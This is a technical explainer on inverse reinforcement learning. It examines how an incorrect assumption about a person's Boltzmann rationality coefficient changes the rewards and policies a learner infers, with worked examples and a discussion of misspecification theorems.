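# How a wrong assumption about human rationality changes inferred rewards and policies

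## The choice model and its rationality coefficient

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer what a person wants from what that person does. Writing a robot's objective by hand is harder than it looks. Even putting a peg in a hole needs a complicated formula, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The alternative is to collect evidence from people, such as demonstrations of the task or stated preferences between two options, and compute which objective best accounts for it.

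That computation needs an assumption about how people choose, because nobody picks the best option every time. The usual assumption is that people pick better options more often, and a single number, the rationality coefficient β, describes how reliably they do so. Designers normally fix this number without knowing its true value. A wrong value can distort the inferred objective, and therefore the behaviour of any machine that pursues it.

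### Rewards, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent takes an action in its current state and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on that state and action. A reward function r assigns each step a number, higher for better. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trajectory (a path through the states) is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and an optimal policy has the highest J.

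Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward function. Some engineers only want a machine that imitates the demonstrator well, so a false reward function doesn't matter to them if the imitation is good. Others want to know what the demonstrator actually prefers, which leaves much less room for error in the inferred reward function.

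Behaviour never fully determines the reward. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so we cannot infer the reward's scale from optimal behaviour. Gleave and Toyer treat such differences as ignorable. Other ambiguities change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

The standard model of imperfect choice takes its name from the Boltzmann distribution in physics. In the general version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) set out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a person facing a set of options C picks option c with probability

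P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability piles up on the best one.

If there are two options and the better one is worth 1 more than the other, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β)).

| β | Probability of the better choice | Errors |
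|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | almost every second choice |
| 1 | 73.1% | about one choice in four |
| 5 | 99.3% | about one choice in 150 |

Only the product of β and the reward gap matters here. Someone with β = 0.1 facing a gap of 10 also chooses correctly 73.1% of the time. So β means nothing apart from the units of reward, and a statement like "this person has a rationality of 5" is incomplete until someone says 5 per what. (Some papers, Skalse and Abate's among them, call β the temperature. In physics the temperature is the inverse, so a high β is a cold, orderly chooser.)

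The options need not be explicitly presented to the person. Jeon and colleagues treat switching off a robot as a choice between two trajectories. In one, the robot moves as it did until the button press and then stays still. In the other, it carries on with its plan. The same formula covers demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops because each type of feedback is treated as a choice from a set of options.

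Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming that a person gets, on average, within some margin ε of the best available reward and is otherwise as random as possible; a wider margin gives a lower β. In another derivation, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the person perceives each option's value with some random error and picks whichever looks highest. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Boltzmann formula. Other error distributions give other formulas, which is one reason *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that researchers should look for richer models. Neither derivation determines what β should be for an actual person.

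### Three forms of the model

For tasks with many steps, the model needs a number for how good each action is. The simplest candidate is the optimal action value Q*(s, a): the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. The person then chooses by a softmax, the exponentiate-and-normalise rule above, over these values:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q*(s, a)).

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, as do many earlier Bayesian methods. Oddly, the form models a person who errs at every step but rates each action as though no further errors will follow.

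The maximum causal entropy model drops that feature. Here the person maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness, which is the entropy of the action probabilities at each state (a measure of how spread out they are) times a weight α. With α = 1/β, the best policy under this combined objective is

π(a | s) = exp(β · [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)]),

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V_soft(s′)],

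V_soft(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q_soft(s, a)),

with the last sum over actions. Gleave and Toyer derive the case β = 1 and call the recursion soft value iteration. It is the ordinary method for computing optimal values, except that a smoothed maximum replaces the hard one. As β grows the smoothing disappears and the two models agree.

At moderate β, the softmax over optimal values and the causal entropy model can predict very different behaviour from the same β and reward. Suppose a corridor has two doors. The right door leads to a single prize worth 1, and the left door leads to ten prizes worth 0.9 each, of which the person may take one. With no discounting and β = 1, the softmax compares 0.9 with 1 and gives a 47.5% probability of going left. The causal entropy model gives 90%, because in a deterministic world it makes the probability of each complete path proportional to the exponential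 of β times its return, and ten of the eleven paths go left. A value of β estimated under one model therefore does not carry over to the other.

For comparisons of two options A and B, the general formula becomes the logistic rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)])).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and chess's Elo ratings use a related model to predict who wins from the difference in points. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses it to learn rewards from people's choices between short video clips of an agent's behaviour. The paper leaves out β but adds a second kind of noise, a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under the logistic rule alone, errors become vanishingly rare as the gap in reward widens. With the random answers included, the better clip never wins more than 95% of the time,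 however much better it is.

### From choices back to rewards

The choice model predicts a person's choices from their rewards, and a learner inverts it to infer the rewards from the choices. The true coefficient β* describes how the person's choices were generated, and the assumed coefficient β̂ is the value the learner uses to interpret them. The learner overestimates the person's rationality if β̂ is above β* and underestimates it if β̂ is below β*.

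The learner can invert the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. It maximises Σ log P(cᵢ | r, β̂) over r, where cᵢ is the i-th choice. Suppose a person prefers A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting reward gap is about 1 if β̂ = 1, about 0.2 if β̂ = 5, and about 10 if β̂ = 0.1.

Demonstrations need more work, since the learner has to plan in order to know what a candidate reward predicts. Gleave and Toyer describe the standard loop for the causal entropy model:

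1. Guess a set of reward weights on features of the task (the colour of a grid square, say).
2. Compute the soft policy for those weights.
3. Compare how often that policy meets each feature with how often the demonstrator did.
4. Raise the weights on features that the demonstrator met more often, lower the others, and go back to step 2.

β̂ enters at step 2, where it decides how sloppy the predicted behaviour is.

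Maximum likelihood returns a single reward function. Bayesian inference returns a probability distribution over all of them, the reward posterior:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, β̂) · P(r),

where P(r) is the prior, the learner's distribution before any data. Say the learner considers just two hypotheses equally likely at the start, that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1, and then sees the person choose A once. The posterior probability that A is better is 52.5% with β̂ = 0.1, 73.1% with β̂ = 1 and 99.3% with β̂ = 5. These are the numbers from the table above, now read backwards as degrees of belief. In the limit of very large β̂, as Jeon and colleagues note, each choice turns into a hard constraint: the chosen option must be worth at least as much as every alternative.

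Many systems leave β out of the choice model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models on people's preferences between answers, gives the comparison rule without β and fits the reward model by maximum likelihood. Kaufmann and colleagues and Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, both observe that leaving β out amounts to setting β̂ = 1. Other work sets β̂ to a fixed value, often by rule of thumb, and uses it for every type of feedback.

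The meaning of β̂ = 1 depends on the units of reward, so it isn't a neutral default. If a designer fixes the units so that good and bad outcomes differ by 100, β̂ = 1 describes a person who practically never errs, and if they differ by 0.01, it describes someone who chooses almost at random.

Simulations can avoid this problem because the coefficient is known. In their main experiments, Bajgar and colleagues give the learner the same coefficient that generated the demonstrations (2 in their gridworlds, 3 in a lunar landing game and 5 on a simulated highway). For a real person, the coefficient is unknown, and according to Kaufmann and colleagues, the learner can't identify β from choices alone unless the person made some of them under a reward the learner already knows.

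### Measuring the damage

Whether a wrong β̂ does harm depends partly on how harm is measured. The most literal measure is the distance between the inferred and true reward parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is a distance between the inferred and true weights, such as the straight-line distance.

A second measure is whether the policy ordering, the ranking of all policies by expected return, has changed. Skalse and Abate prove that a change to the reward function preserves this ordering if and only if it is made up of one or more of three kinds of change. The first multiplies the reward by a positive constant. The second, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step from s to s′, for any function Φ of the state. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel until only a constant for the starting state remains. The third shifts reward between the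 possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed.

The last measure, regret, depends only on consequences. It is the true reward that a machine loses by optimising the inferred reward instead of the true one. Ghosal and colleagues use a normalised version, in which they optimise the average reward function under the posterior and score the resulting behaviour by the true reward.

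These measures can disagree sharply. Let three options A, B and C have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and consider three mistaken inferences.

| Inferred rewards (A, B, C) | Distance from the truth | Policy ordering | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20 | 20.1 | unchanged | 0 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1.4 | changed | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1.9 | 1.0 | changed | 1 |

The inference closest to the truth leads to a worse policy because it ranks B above C. The other inferences, including the one furthest from the truth, do not make the policy worse.

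Inferred rewards must also do more than rank the single options correctly to order policies correctly, because policies can randomise. Suppose the inferred rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1.5 and 2. These rank the three options correctly, but they favour choosing B for certain over a gamble with a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A. The gamble is worth 1.2 under both the true and the inferred rewards, whereas B is truly worth 1 but has an inferred reward of 1.5.

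Theoretical and experimental results on how much a wrong β̂ matters seem to contradict each other. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using the Boltzmann model recovers the true policy ordering for any positive β̂ it assumes, and that the same holds for the weight in the causal entropy model. Ghosal and colleagues report from simulations that overestimating rationality can make the inferred reward much less accurate and greatly increase regret. A correct policy ordering guarantees zero regret, so the theorem and the experiments must apply to different conditions.

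## When a wrong coefficient only rescales the reward

Boltzmann choices depend only on the product of the coefficient and the reward, so a learner that assumes the wrong coefficient can still match a person's behaviour perfectly by rescaling the reward to compensate. Skalse and Abate's theorem follows from this, as do most of the limits on where it applies.

### The rescaling identity

Suppose a person with true coefficient β* chooses repeatedly from the same options, and the learner sees so many choices that it knows the probability of each one exactly. The learner then looks for rewards r̂ that produce those probabilities under its own coefficient β̂. In the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities equals β times the difference in their rewards. So r̂ fits the data perfectly if, for every pair of options c and c′,

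β̂ · [r̂(c) − r̂(c′)] = β* · [r*(c) − r*(c′)],

where r* is the true reward. Dividing by β̂ gives

r̂(c) = (β*/β̂) · r*(c) + k

for some constant k. Adding the same amount to every option changes no choice, so no data can reveal k. Apart from that constant, the learner recovers the true reward multiplied by β*/β̂.

Suppose a person with β* = 1 chooses among three actions, A, B and C, with true rewards 0, 1 and 2. They pick A 9.0% of the time, B 24.5% and C 66.5%. C is chosen 7.39 times as often as A, and the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 2, so the learner infers that β̂ times the reward gap between A and C is 2. If it fixes the reward of A at 0, it infers a reward of 1/β̂ for B and 2/β̂ for C.

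| Assumed β̂ | Factor β*/β̂ | Inferred rewards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0, 10, 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0, 2, 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 |

Overestimating rationality shrinks the inferred reward. If the learner assumes that this person rarely errs, their picking A or B a third of the time implies that the options are nearly equal in value. Underestimating rationality inflates the reward, because someone who errs often but still picks C two times in three must value C much more than A or B.

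In every row, B's inferred reward is halfway between those of A and C, as its true reward is. This preserves the ranking of gambles as well as of single options. A β̂ ten times too low produces rewards of 0, 10 and 20, the same harmless rewards as in the earlier comparison of measures.

### The same identity when choices have consequences

In a sequential task, the person compares optimal action values, which depend on later rewards and later choices. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every return by c. The best plan does not change, so each optimal action value Q* is also multiplied by c. With c = β*/β̂, the learner and the person have the same product of coefficient and action value, so the softmax gives the same policy.

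For example, a person at a gate can take a prize worth 3 and stop, or walk on for no immediate reward to a garden and take either a large prize worth 5 or a small one worth 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, walking on is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is 1.5 more than stopping. At β* = 1, the person walks on 81.8% of the time. A learner that assumes β̂ = 2 can halve all the rewards, to 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5. Walking on is then worth 2.25, which is 0.75 more than stopping, and since 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, the learner predicts the same 81.8%.

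Sequential choices leave more than a constant in the reward undetermined. Suppose we add 1.8 to the reward for walking on and subtract 2 from both prizes in the garden. The large prize is still worth 4 more than the small one, and walking on is still worth 1.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.5. This change, called potential shaping, leaves every choice probability the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the two reward functions. The same is true of moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average fixed. The learner therefore recovers the true reward multiplied by β*/β̂, up to these two kinds of change, neither of which affects how policies are ranked.

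### A framework for wrong assumptions

Skalse and Abate ask more generally which wrong assumptions about a person's behaviour, including a wrong coefficient, still let a learner infer a usable reward. They define a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The person behaves according to a model g, and the learner assumes a model f. With unlimited data, the learner infers a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward.

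Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether R̂ is good enough. R̂ and R* must give the same policy ordering under the stricter standard, but only the same optimal policies under the looser one. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every R̂ the learner could infer meets the chosen standard, whatever the true reward is.

The definition also requires that the models f and g differ, that f meet the standard when the person really does behave according to f, and that f be able to produce every policy that g can produce. Without the last condition, the observed behaviour might not fit any of the learner's candidate rewards, and what the learner infers would then depend on the details of the algorithm.

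A lemma shows that, under this definition, the errors f tolerates are the ones we get by changing the reward in a way the standard permits and then applying f. We can therefore find every such error by listing the permitted changes and working out how each one affects the predicted behaviour.

### The theorems on the coefficient

The only reward changes that preserve the ordering of policies are positive scaling, potential shaping and shifts of reward between outcomes that don't change expected values. Potential shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax. Only scaling therefore affects a Boltzmann-rational policy, and scaling the reward by c has the same effect as scaling β by c.

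By Theorem 3.2, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the true policy ordering if the person is Boltzmann-rational, even if the person's positive coefficient differs from the one the learner assumes. The guarantee covers no other kind of error. The coefficient can depend on the reward function, so someone with strong preferences might choose more carefully than someone with weak ones, but it must be the same in every state of the task.

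Even a small error of another kind can change which option the learner prefers. Suppose options A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and a person picks A 10% of the time, B 20% and C 70%. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives similar probabilities of 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%, but no value of β gives the person's exact probabilities. A learner with β̂ = 1 infers rewards of 0, 0.69 and 1.95. It therefore values a gamble with a 40% chance of C and a 60% chance of A at 0.78, and prefers it to getting B for certain. The gamble is actually worth 0.8, while B is worth 1.

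The learner in this example still correctly infers that C is best. This follows from Theorem 3.1, which uses the looser standard that only the optimal policies have to come out right. Skalse and Abate consider all models in which a person takes every action with some positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often. If the learner's model belongs to this class and, like the Boltzmann model, can account for any policy that gives each action a positive probability, then the learner finds the true optimal policies whenever the person's behaviour also belongs to the class. The learner infers that the most frequent action in each state is the best one, which is true for any behaviour in the class, whatever the exact probabilities.

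A machine that only needs an optimal policy for the same task can assume the wrong β and still find one, provided that it has unlimited data and may assign any reward to any step. Under the same conditions, it can also wrongly assume that the person is equally careful in every state, or overlook that they act at random one time in ten.

The causal entropy model falls outside the class because it can give a suboptimal action a high probability. In the corridor described earlier, a person who follows that model goes left 90% of the time, although the best prize lies to the right. A learner that assumes a softmax over optimal values would conclude that left is better by about 2.2. Although both coefficients equal 1, the learner ranks the doors wrongly because it assumes the wrong form of model.

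If the person and the learner both use the causal entropy form, a wrong coefficient is harmless again. This is Theorem 3.4, which Skalse and Abate state for the entropy weight α = 1/β. The person maximises J(π) + α · H(π), where H is the discounted entropy of the policy. Multiplying the reward by c gives c · J(π) + α · H(π), and the policy that maximises this also maximises J(π) + (α/c) · H(π). So a larger reward acts like a smaller entropy weight, which is the same thing as a larger β, and the inferred reward is once more β*/β̂ times the true one. (The printed proof multiplies the weight by c where it should divide. The theorem survives the correction.)

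The same rescaling appears at each step of the soft value recursion. An ordinary maximum doubles when its inputs double, but a smoothed maximum does so only if β also halves. A learner that assumes half the true β can therefore fit the same behavior by doubling the rewards.

The theorems on the coefficient require β̂ to be positive and finite, so none of this carries over to a learner that assumes perfect choice, the limit of infinite β̂. Skalse and Abate show that the optimality model cannot recover the policy ordering even when it is correct, because optimal behaviour does not reveal how much worse the other actions are. The model also tolerates no misspecification under the looser standard.

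### Why the discount factor and the transition model are different

A learner also has to assume how strongly the person discounts later rewards and what each action leads to. These assumptions enter the model as parameters, just as β does, but errors in them are much more dangerous. Theorem 3.7 in the 2023 paper implies that none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies under a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition model. (For the discount factor, there is an exception for environments where actions have no influence on the next state.)

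That theorem does not measure how wrong a reward function is, since one with almost the right ordering fails the test just as one with the reverse ordering does. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ordering, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would give one.

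The proof needs a measure of distance between reward functions that isn't fooled by harmless changes. The STARC distance works as follows:

1. For each of the two reward functions, consider every reward function that differs from it only by potential shaping or by shifts between outcomes, and pick the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide each result by its length, which removes the scale (a result of length zero stays as it is).
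3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two.

A STARC distance of 0 means the policy orderings are identical, and 1 means they are opposite. Values near 0.5 mean the two reward functions are nearly unrelated, and almost all randomly chosen pairs lie there. For example, the rewards 0, 10 and 20 are at distance 0 from the rewards 0, 1 and 2, and at distance 1 from the rewards 2, 1 and 0. A small STARC distance also limits how much true reward anyone can lose by using the inferred reward to choose one policy over another.

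By this measure, an error in β of any size adds no error to the inferred reward. By contrast, if the assumed discount factor is wrong, however slightly, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. This follows from Theorem 4 in the 2024 paper, which covers every model whose policy does not change under potential shaping, including the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, in any environment where actions matter.

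In the gate and garden example, suppose the person discounts at 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89, with β̂ correct. The learner might infer that walking on gives an immediate reward of 178.05, the large prize is worth −195 and the small one −199. At a discount factor of 0.89, walking on is worth 178.05 − 173.55 = 4.5, so this reward function fits the person's choices perfectly. At 0.9, walking on is worth only 2.55, less than the 3 for stopping. A machine that optimises the inferred reward at the person's actual discount factor therefore stops at the gate and forgoes 1.5.

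The learner went wrong because potential shaping uses the discount factor. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 can't detect shaping done with 0.89, but this shaping causes distortion when the true factor is 0.9, and we can make the distortion as large as we like by shifting more reward. Which changes to the reward are undetectable depends on the discount factor and the transitions, but not on the coefficient β, as long as β is positive.

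Theorem 5 is the counterpart for the transition model. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands directly to the right or on either neighbouring diagonal, each with probability one third. One reward function assigns 1 to each of these three moves, while another assigns −1 to the direct move and 2 to each diagonal. Both average 1, so a person on the slippery grid would step right equally often under either. On a grid without slipping, stepping right gets a reward of 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. Even a slight difference in how slippery the grid is can cause such errors if the rewards are extreme enough.

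These two theorems describe the worst case, in which a single pair of reward functions is enough to void the guarantee, and few people would consider a reward of 178.05 followed by a loss of 195 a plausible account of someone's preferences. Limiting the candidate rewards can help. For instance, if the learner knows that only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

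Both theorems also compare the true and inferred rewards under the same discount factor and transition model. A machine that plans with a discount factor of 0.89 throughout would correctly walk on to the garden, because the model that fits the person's choices also makes their most frequent action the best one. Problems arise when someone uses the inferred reward outside the model that produced it. This still matters to anyone who wants to know what a person values. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary fairly widely.

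### What the harmlessness of β depends on

The theorems on β assume unlimited data. When the learner sees only a few choices, the prior affects the inferred reward, and it usually isn't rescaled to match β̂. A finite sample also makes the learner's estimate of the person's policy slightly inaccurate, and the 2024 paper finds that even small inaccuracies in observed behaviour can cause large errors in the worst case. Later sections cover both problems.

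The true coefficient β* must also be positive and the same across all the data. If β* is 0, the choices contain no information about the reward. If it is negative, the person chooses worse options more often, and the learner infers the reverse ordering. If the person is careful on some questions and careless on others, the factor β*/β̂ differs between them, so no single rescaling of the reward fits all the choices. A later section covers such cases.

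The rescaled reward must also be among the candidates the learner considers. This holds for weighted sums of features with unrestricted weights, since multiplying all the weights by the same number gives another candidate. It may not hold if the learner accepts only rewards between 0 and 1. If the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 and β̂ is five times too low, the learner needs rewards of 0, 2.5 and 5, and the last two are outside the range. Many learners fix the length of the weight vector to settle the scale, so they can't rescale the reward whether β̂ is too high or too low. Skalse and Abate show that their results largely carry over to restricted sets of rewards, but only if the assumed model can still reproduce the observed policy with a reward from the set.

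In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) state this requirement as an explicit bound. They study a learner that chooses the environments where an expert demonstrates a task, so that the inferred reward also works in environments with different transitions. (Skalse and Abate's guarantees hold only for the environment of the demonstrations, and a reward learned in one environment may fail in another even if every assumption was correct.) The expert follows the causal entropy model, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a weight vector θ of length at most B.

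The main analysis assumes that the learner knows the expert's coefficient. In an appendix, Villin and colleagues drop this assumption and arrive at the familiar identity: the expert behaves as if the coefficient were β̂ and the weights were (β*/β̂) · θ. This works as long as

(β*/β̂) · ‖θ‖ ≤ B,

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Overestimating the expert's rationality shrinks the weights and can never break the bound, whereas underestimating it can. The paper's experiments use β̂ = 20 and B = 1. With those settings, a true weight vector of length 0.5 leaves room for an expert with a coefficient of up to 40.

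Their guarantee that the reward transfers to other environments holds under much narrower conditions than the identity. The rescaled weights must lie within 1/R of the true ones, measured only in the directions that demonstrations can reveal, and R grows with β̂ and with the square of the demonstration length. For the 100-step demonstrations in the experiments, R is 202,000. If the part of θ that demonstrations can reveal has length 0.5, the guarantee covers an error in β̂ of only about 0.001%. This limit comes from the proof technique, and larger errors may well do little harm in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

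Finally, the way the inferred reward is used must not depend on its scale. With β̂ = 5 in the three-action example, the inferred advantage of B over A is 0.2, while the true advantage is 1. If delivering B carries an energy penalty of 0.5, a machine that weighs this penalty against the inferred advantage won't deliver B, even though the true advantage is twice the penalty. The inferred ranking of A, B and C is correct, but β̂ has rescaled the advantage without rescaling the penalty.

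Villin and colleagues' measure of loss depends on scale in a similar way, because it counts the entropy bonus as part of the value, with weight 1/β̂. They show that a wrong β̂ then adds a loss that more demonstrations cannot remove and that grows at most with the square of (β*/β̂ − 1). Suppose that B is worth 1 more than A, with β* = 1 and β̂ = 2. The learner infers a gap of 0.5, and its policy picks B 73.1% of the time, just as the person did. With the entropy bonus weighted at 1/β̂, the ideal policy for the true gap picks B 88.1% of the time, and the learned policy's value is about 0.04 lower. A machine that maximised the inferred reward without an entropy bonus would pick B every time and lose no reward.

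## How the assumed coefficient sharpens, flattens and reorders beliefs about reward

Many learners are not free to make up for a wrong β̂ by rescaling the reward. Some consider only a short list of reward functions. Others have a prior that makes large rewards improbable, or require every candidate reward to have the same length. The error then changes how confident the learner is, or how it ranks the options. (The numerical examples below are original calculations made for illustration, not results from the papers.)

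### Confidence from ten choices

Suppose a learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that A is better than B by 1 and that B is better than A by 1. A person then picks A six times and B four times. Under the logistic rule, each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(β̂), and each choice of B divides them by the same factor. The four choices of B cancel four choices of A, which leaves odds of exp(2β̂).

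| β̂ | Odds that A is better | Belief that A is better | Lead needed for 95% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 to 1 | 59.9% | 15 choices |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% | 3 choices |
| 5 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% | 1 choice |

If β* is 0.2, the first row is correct, and B is the better option for two in five people who pick A six times out of ten. A learner with β̂ = 5 would calculate that proportion as about one in 22,000.

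Underestimating β* has the opposite effect. If β* is 1, a learner with β̂ = 0.2 needs a lead of 15 choices to reach the confidence that a lead of 3 justifies.

The overconfident learner cannot tell from its posterior that something is wrong, because the posterior only compares the two hypotheses with each other. With β̂ = 5, the learner expects about one error in 150 choices, so even if A is better, the probability of exactly four choices of B in ten is about 4 in 10 million. The data are 22,026 times less likely still if B is better. A gap of 0.08 in favour of A would fit the six-to-four split perfectly, but neither hypothesis allows it.

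Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, measure a learner's confidence by the entropy of its beliefs, where lower entropy means more confidence. They call a learner risk-seeking if its entropy is lower than that of an ideal learner with the correct model of the person, and risk-averse if it is higher. They use these terms for errors about which options a person has, and Ghosal and colleagues apply them to errors about β. The entropies in the table are 0.97, 0.53 and 0.0007 bits, where 1 bit means complete uncertainty between the two hypotheses.

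All three learners in the table favour A and differ only in how sure they are. If they start with an opinion, they may also disagree about which option is better. Suppose earlier evidence has made each of them 90% sure that B is better. After the same ten choices, the belief that A is better is 14% with β̂ = 0.2, 45% with β̂ = 1 and 99.96% with β̂ = 5. The learner switches from favouring B to favouring A if β̂ is above 1.1.

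### A wrong coefficient works like a wrong prior

Let u be β̂ · r, the product that determines the choice probabilities. Doubling β̂ changes the learner's prior over u in the same way as doubling every reward in its prior. After seeing the same choices, a learner with a doubled β̂ and a learner with doubled prior rewards therefore differ only in the scale of the rewards they infer.

A Bayesian learner with the wrong β̂ therefore ranks policies exactly like a learner that knows β* but has stretched its prior by a factor of β̂/β*. In the example above, a learner with β̂ = 5 that watches a person with β* = 0.2 reasons as if it had the right coefficient and was certain that A and B differ by 25. This is why it infers so much from a lead of two choices.

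With a Gaussian prior, which is a bell curve over possible rewards, multiplying β̂ by k is equivalent to multiplying the prior's standard deviation by k. (If the prior's mean isn't 0, the mean has to be multiplied by k as well.) For independent rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the most probable reward function is the one that minimises

−Σ log P(cᵢ | u) + ‖u‖² / (2β̂²σ²).

The first term measures how badly u fits the choices. The second is a regulariser, a penalty on large values that stops the learner from drawing strong conclusions from weak evidence. Halving β̂ makes this penalty four times as strong.

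We can also analyse the six-to-four split with a Gaussian prior on the reward gap between A and B, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, instead of the two hypotheses. The most probable gap then implies that the person picks A 50.9% of the time if β̂ is 0.2, 57.1% if it is 1 and 59.8% if it is 5, so the prediction gets closer to the observed 60% as β̂ rises.

The Gaussian prior also limits overconfidence. The learner's belief that A is better never exceeds about 75%, however high β̂ is, because the prior allows small gaps and a small gap explains the split well. The 99.995% belief in the earlier table required both a high β̂ and hypotheses that ruled out small gaps.

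Even with a Gaussian prior, β̂ can change the order of two values. Suppose the reward has two features, each with a weight whose prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In 80 comparisons the options differ only in the first feature, and the person picks the option with more of it 56 times (70%). In another 20 they differ only in the second, and the person picks the option with more of it 16 times (80%). The most probable weights make the first feature more valuable if β̂ is below about 0.51, because there is more evidence for it, and the second more valuable if β̂ is above that, because the person favoured it more consistently. With a hundred times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the threshold falls to about 0.05.

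Designers often have to guess the width of the prior as well as β̂. Bajgar and colleagues start with a standard deviation of 50 for their lunar landing game and 1 for their simulated highway, to roughly match the size of the rewards in each. In both tasks the program adjusts the width during training, so it could in principle offset at least part of an error in β̂. For two Atari games they fix the width at 0.5, so the program can't make this correction.

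A wrong β̂ is harmless under some priors, at least with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate consider a set of likely reward functions that contains the true one with probability 1 − δ. If the learner returns a reward function from this set whenever one fits, and its model is robust within the set, it recovers the true policy ordering with probability at least 1 − δ. Their example is a set of sparse rewards. If sparse means zero almost everywhere, multiplying a sparse reward by β*/β̂ keeps it sparse, so the learner can still compensate for the wrong β̂ by rescaling the reward. A prior that favours rewards of a particular size does not allow this.

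### One choice that supports opposite conclusions

A single choice can support one hypothesis at a low β̂ and another at a high β̂, even if the learner considers both equally likely beforehand. Suppose a person can take three routes to work, one beautiful, one pleasant and one ugly, and takes the pleasant one. The learner considers two explanations:

- The person likes scenery, and the beautiful, pleasant and ugly routes are worth 1, 0.5 and −1.
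- The person is indifferent to scenery, and all three routes are worth the same.

Indifference gives the pleasant route a probability of one third whatever β̂ is. If the person likes scenery, the probability is

1 / (1 + exp(0.5β̂) + exp(−1.5β̂)).

This starts at one third for β̂ = 0, rises to 36.3% at β̂ = 0.55, returns to one third at β̂ = 1.22 and then falls towards zero. The learner therefore concludes that the person probably likes scenery if β̂ is below 1.22, and favours indifference if it is above.

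We can see why from approximations to the Boltzmann formula for very low and very high β̂. When β̂ is low,

log P(c) ≈ −log n + β̂ · [r(c) − average reward],

where n is the number of options. What counts is how far the chosen option is above the average. If the person likes scenery, the average route is worth 0.17 and the pleasant one 0.5, so the choice is evidence for liking scenery. When β̂ is high,

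log P(c) ≈ −β̂ · [highest reward − r(c)] − log m,

where m is the number of options tied for best. What counts now is how far the chosen option falls short of the best one. Someone who likes scenery and hardly ever errs would have taken the beautiful route, so the choice is evidence for indifference.

The evidence from one morning is slight, but it accumulates. Suppose the person takes the pleasant route on 20 mornings. The inferred probability that they like scenery is then 85% with β̂ = 0.55, 50% with β̂ = 1.22 and 1% with β̂ = 2.

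A single choice between two options cannot produce such a reversal. The probability of the choice depends only on β̂ times the difference in value between the options, so the hypothesis under which the chosen option has the larger advantage gives the choice a higher probability at every positive β̂. A reversal can happen with three or more options because the learner also has to weigh the options the person might have picked by mistake against those they should have picked.

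### Reversals that survive unlimited data

More data usually reduces the influence of the prior, but it doesn't help a learner if none of its candidate rewards has the size that the observed choices require. A common cause of this problem is fixing the length of the reward vector. In the gridworlds of Ghosal and colleagues, for example, the reward consists of four numbers, one for each tile colour, and their squares must sum to 1. Every candidate therefore lies on a sphere, and the learner considers a grid of 1,000 points on it.

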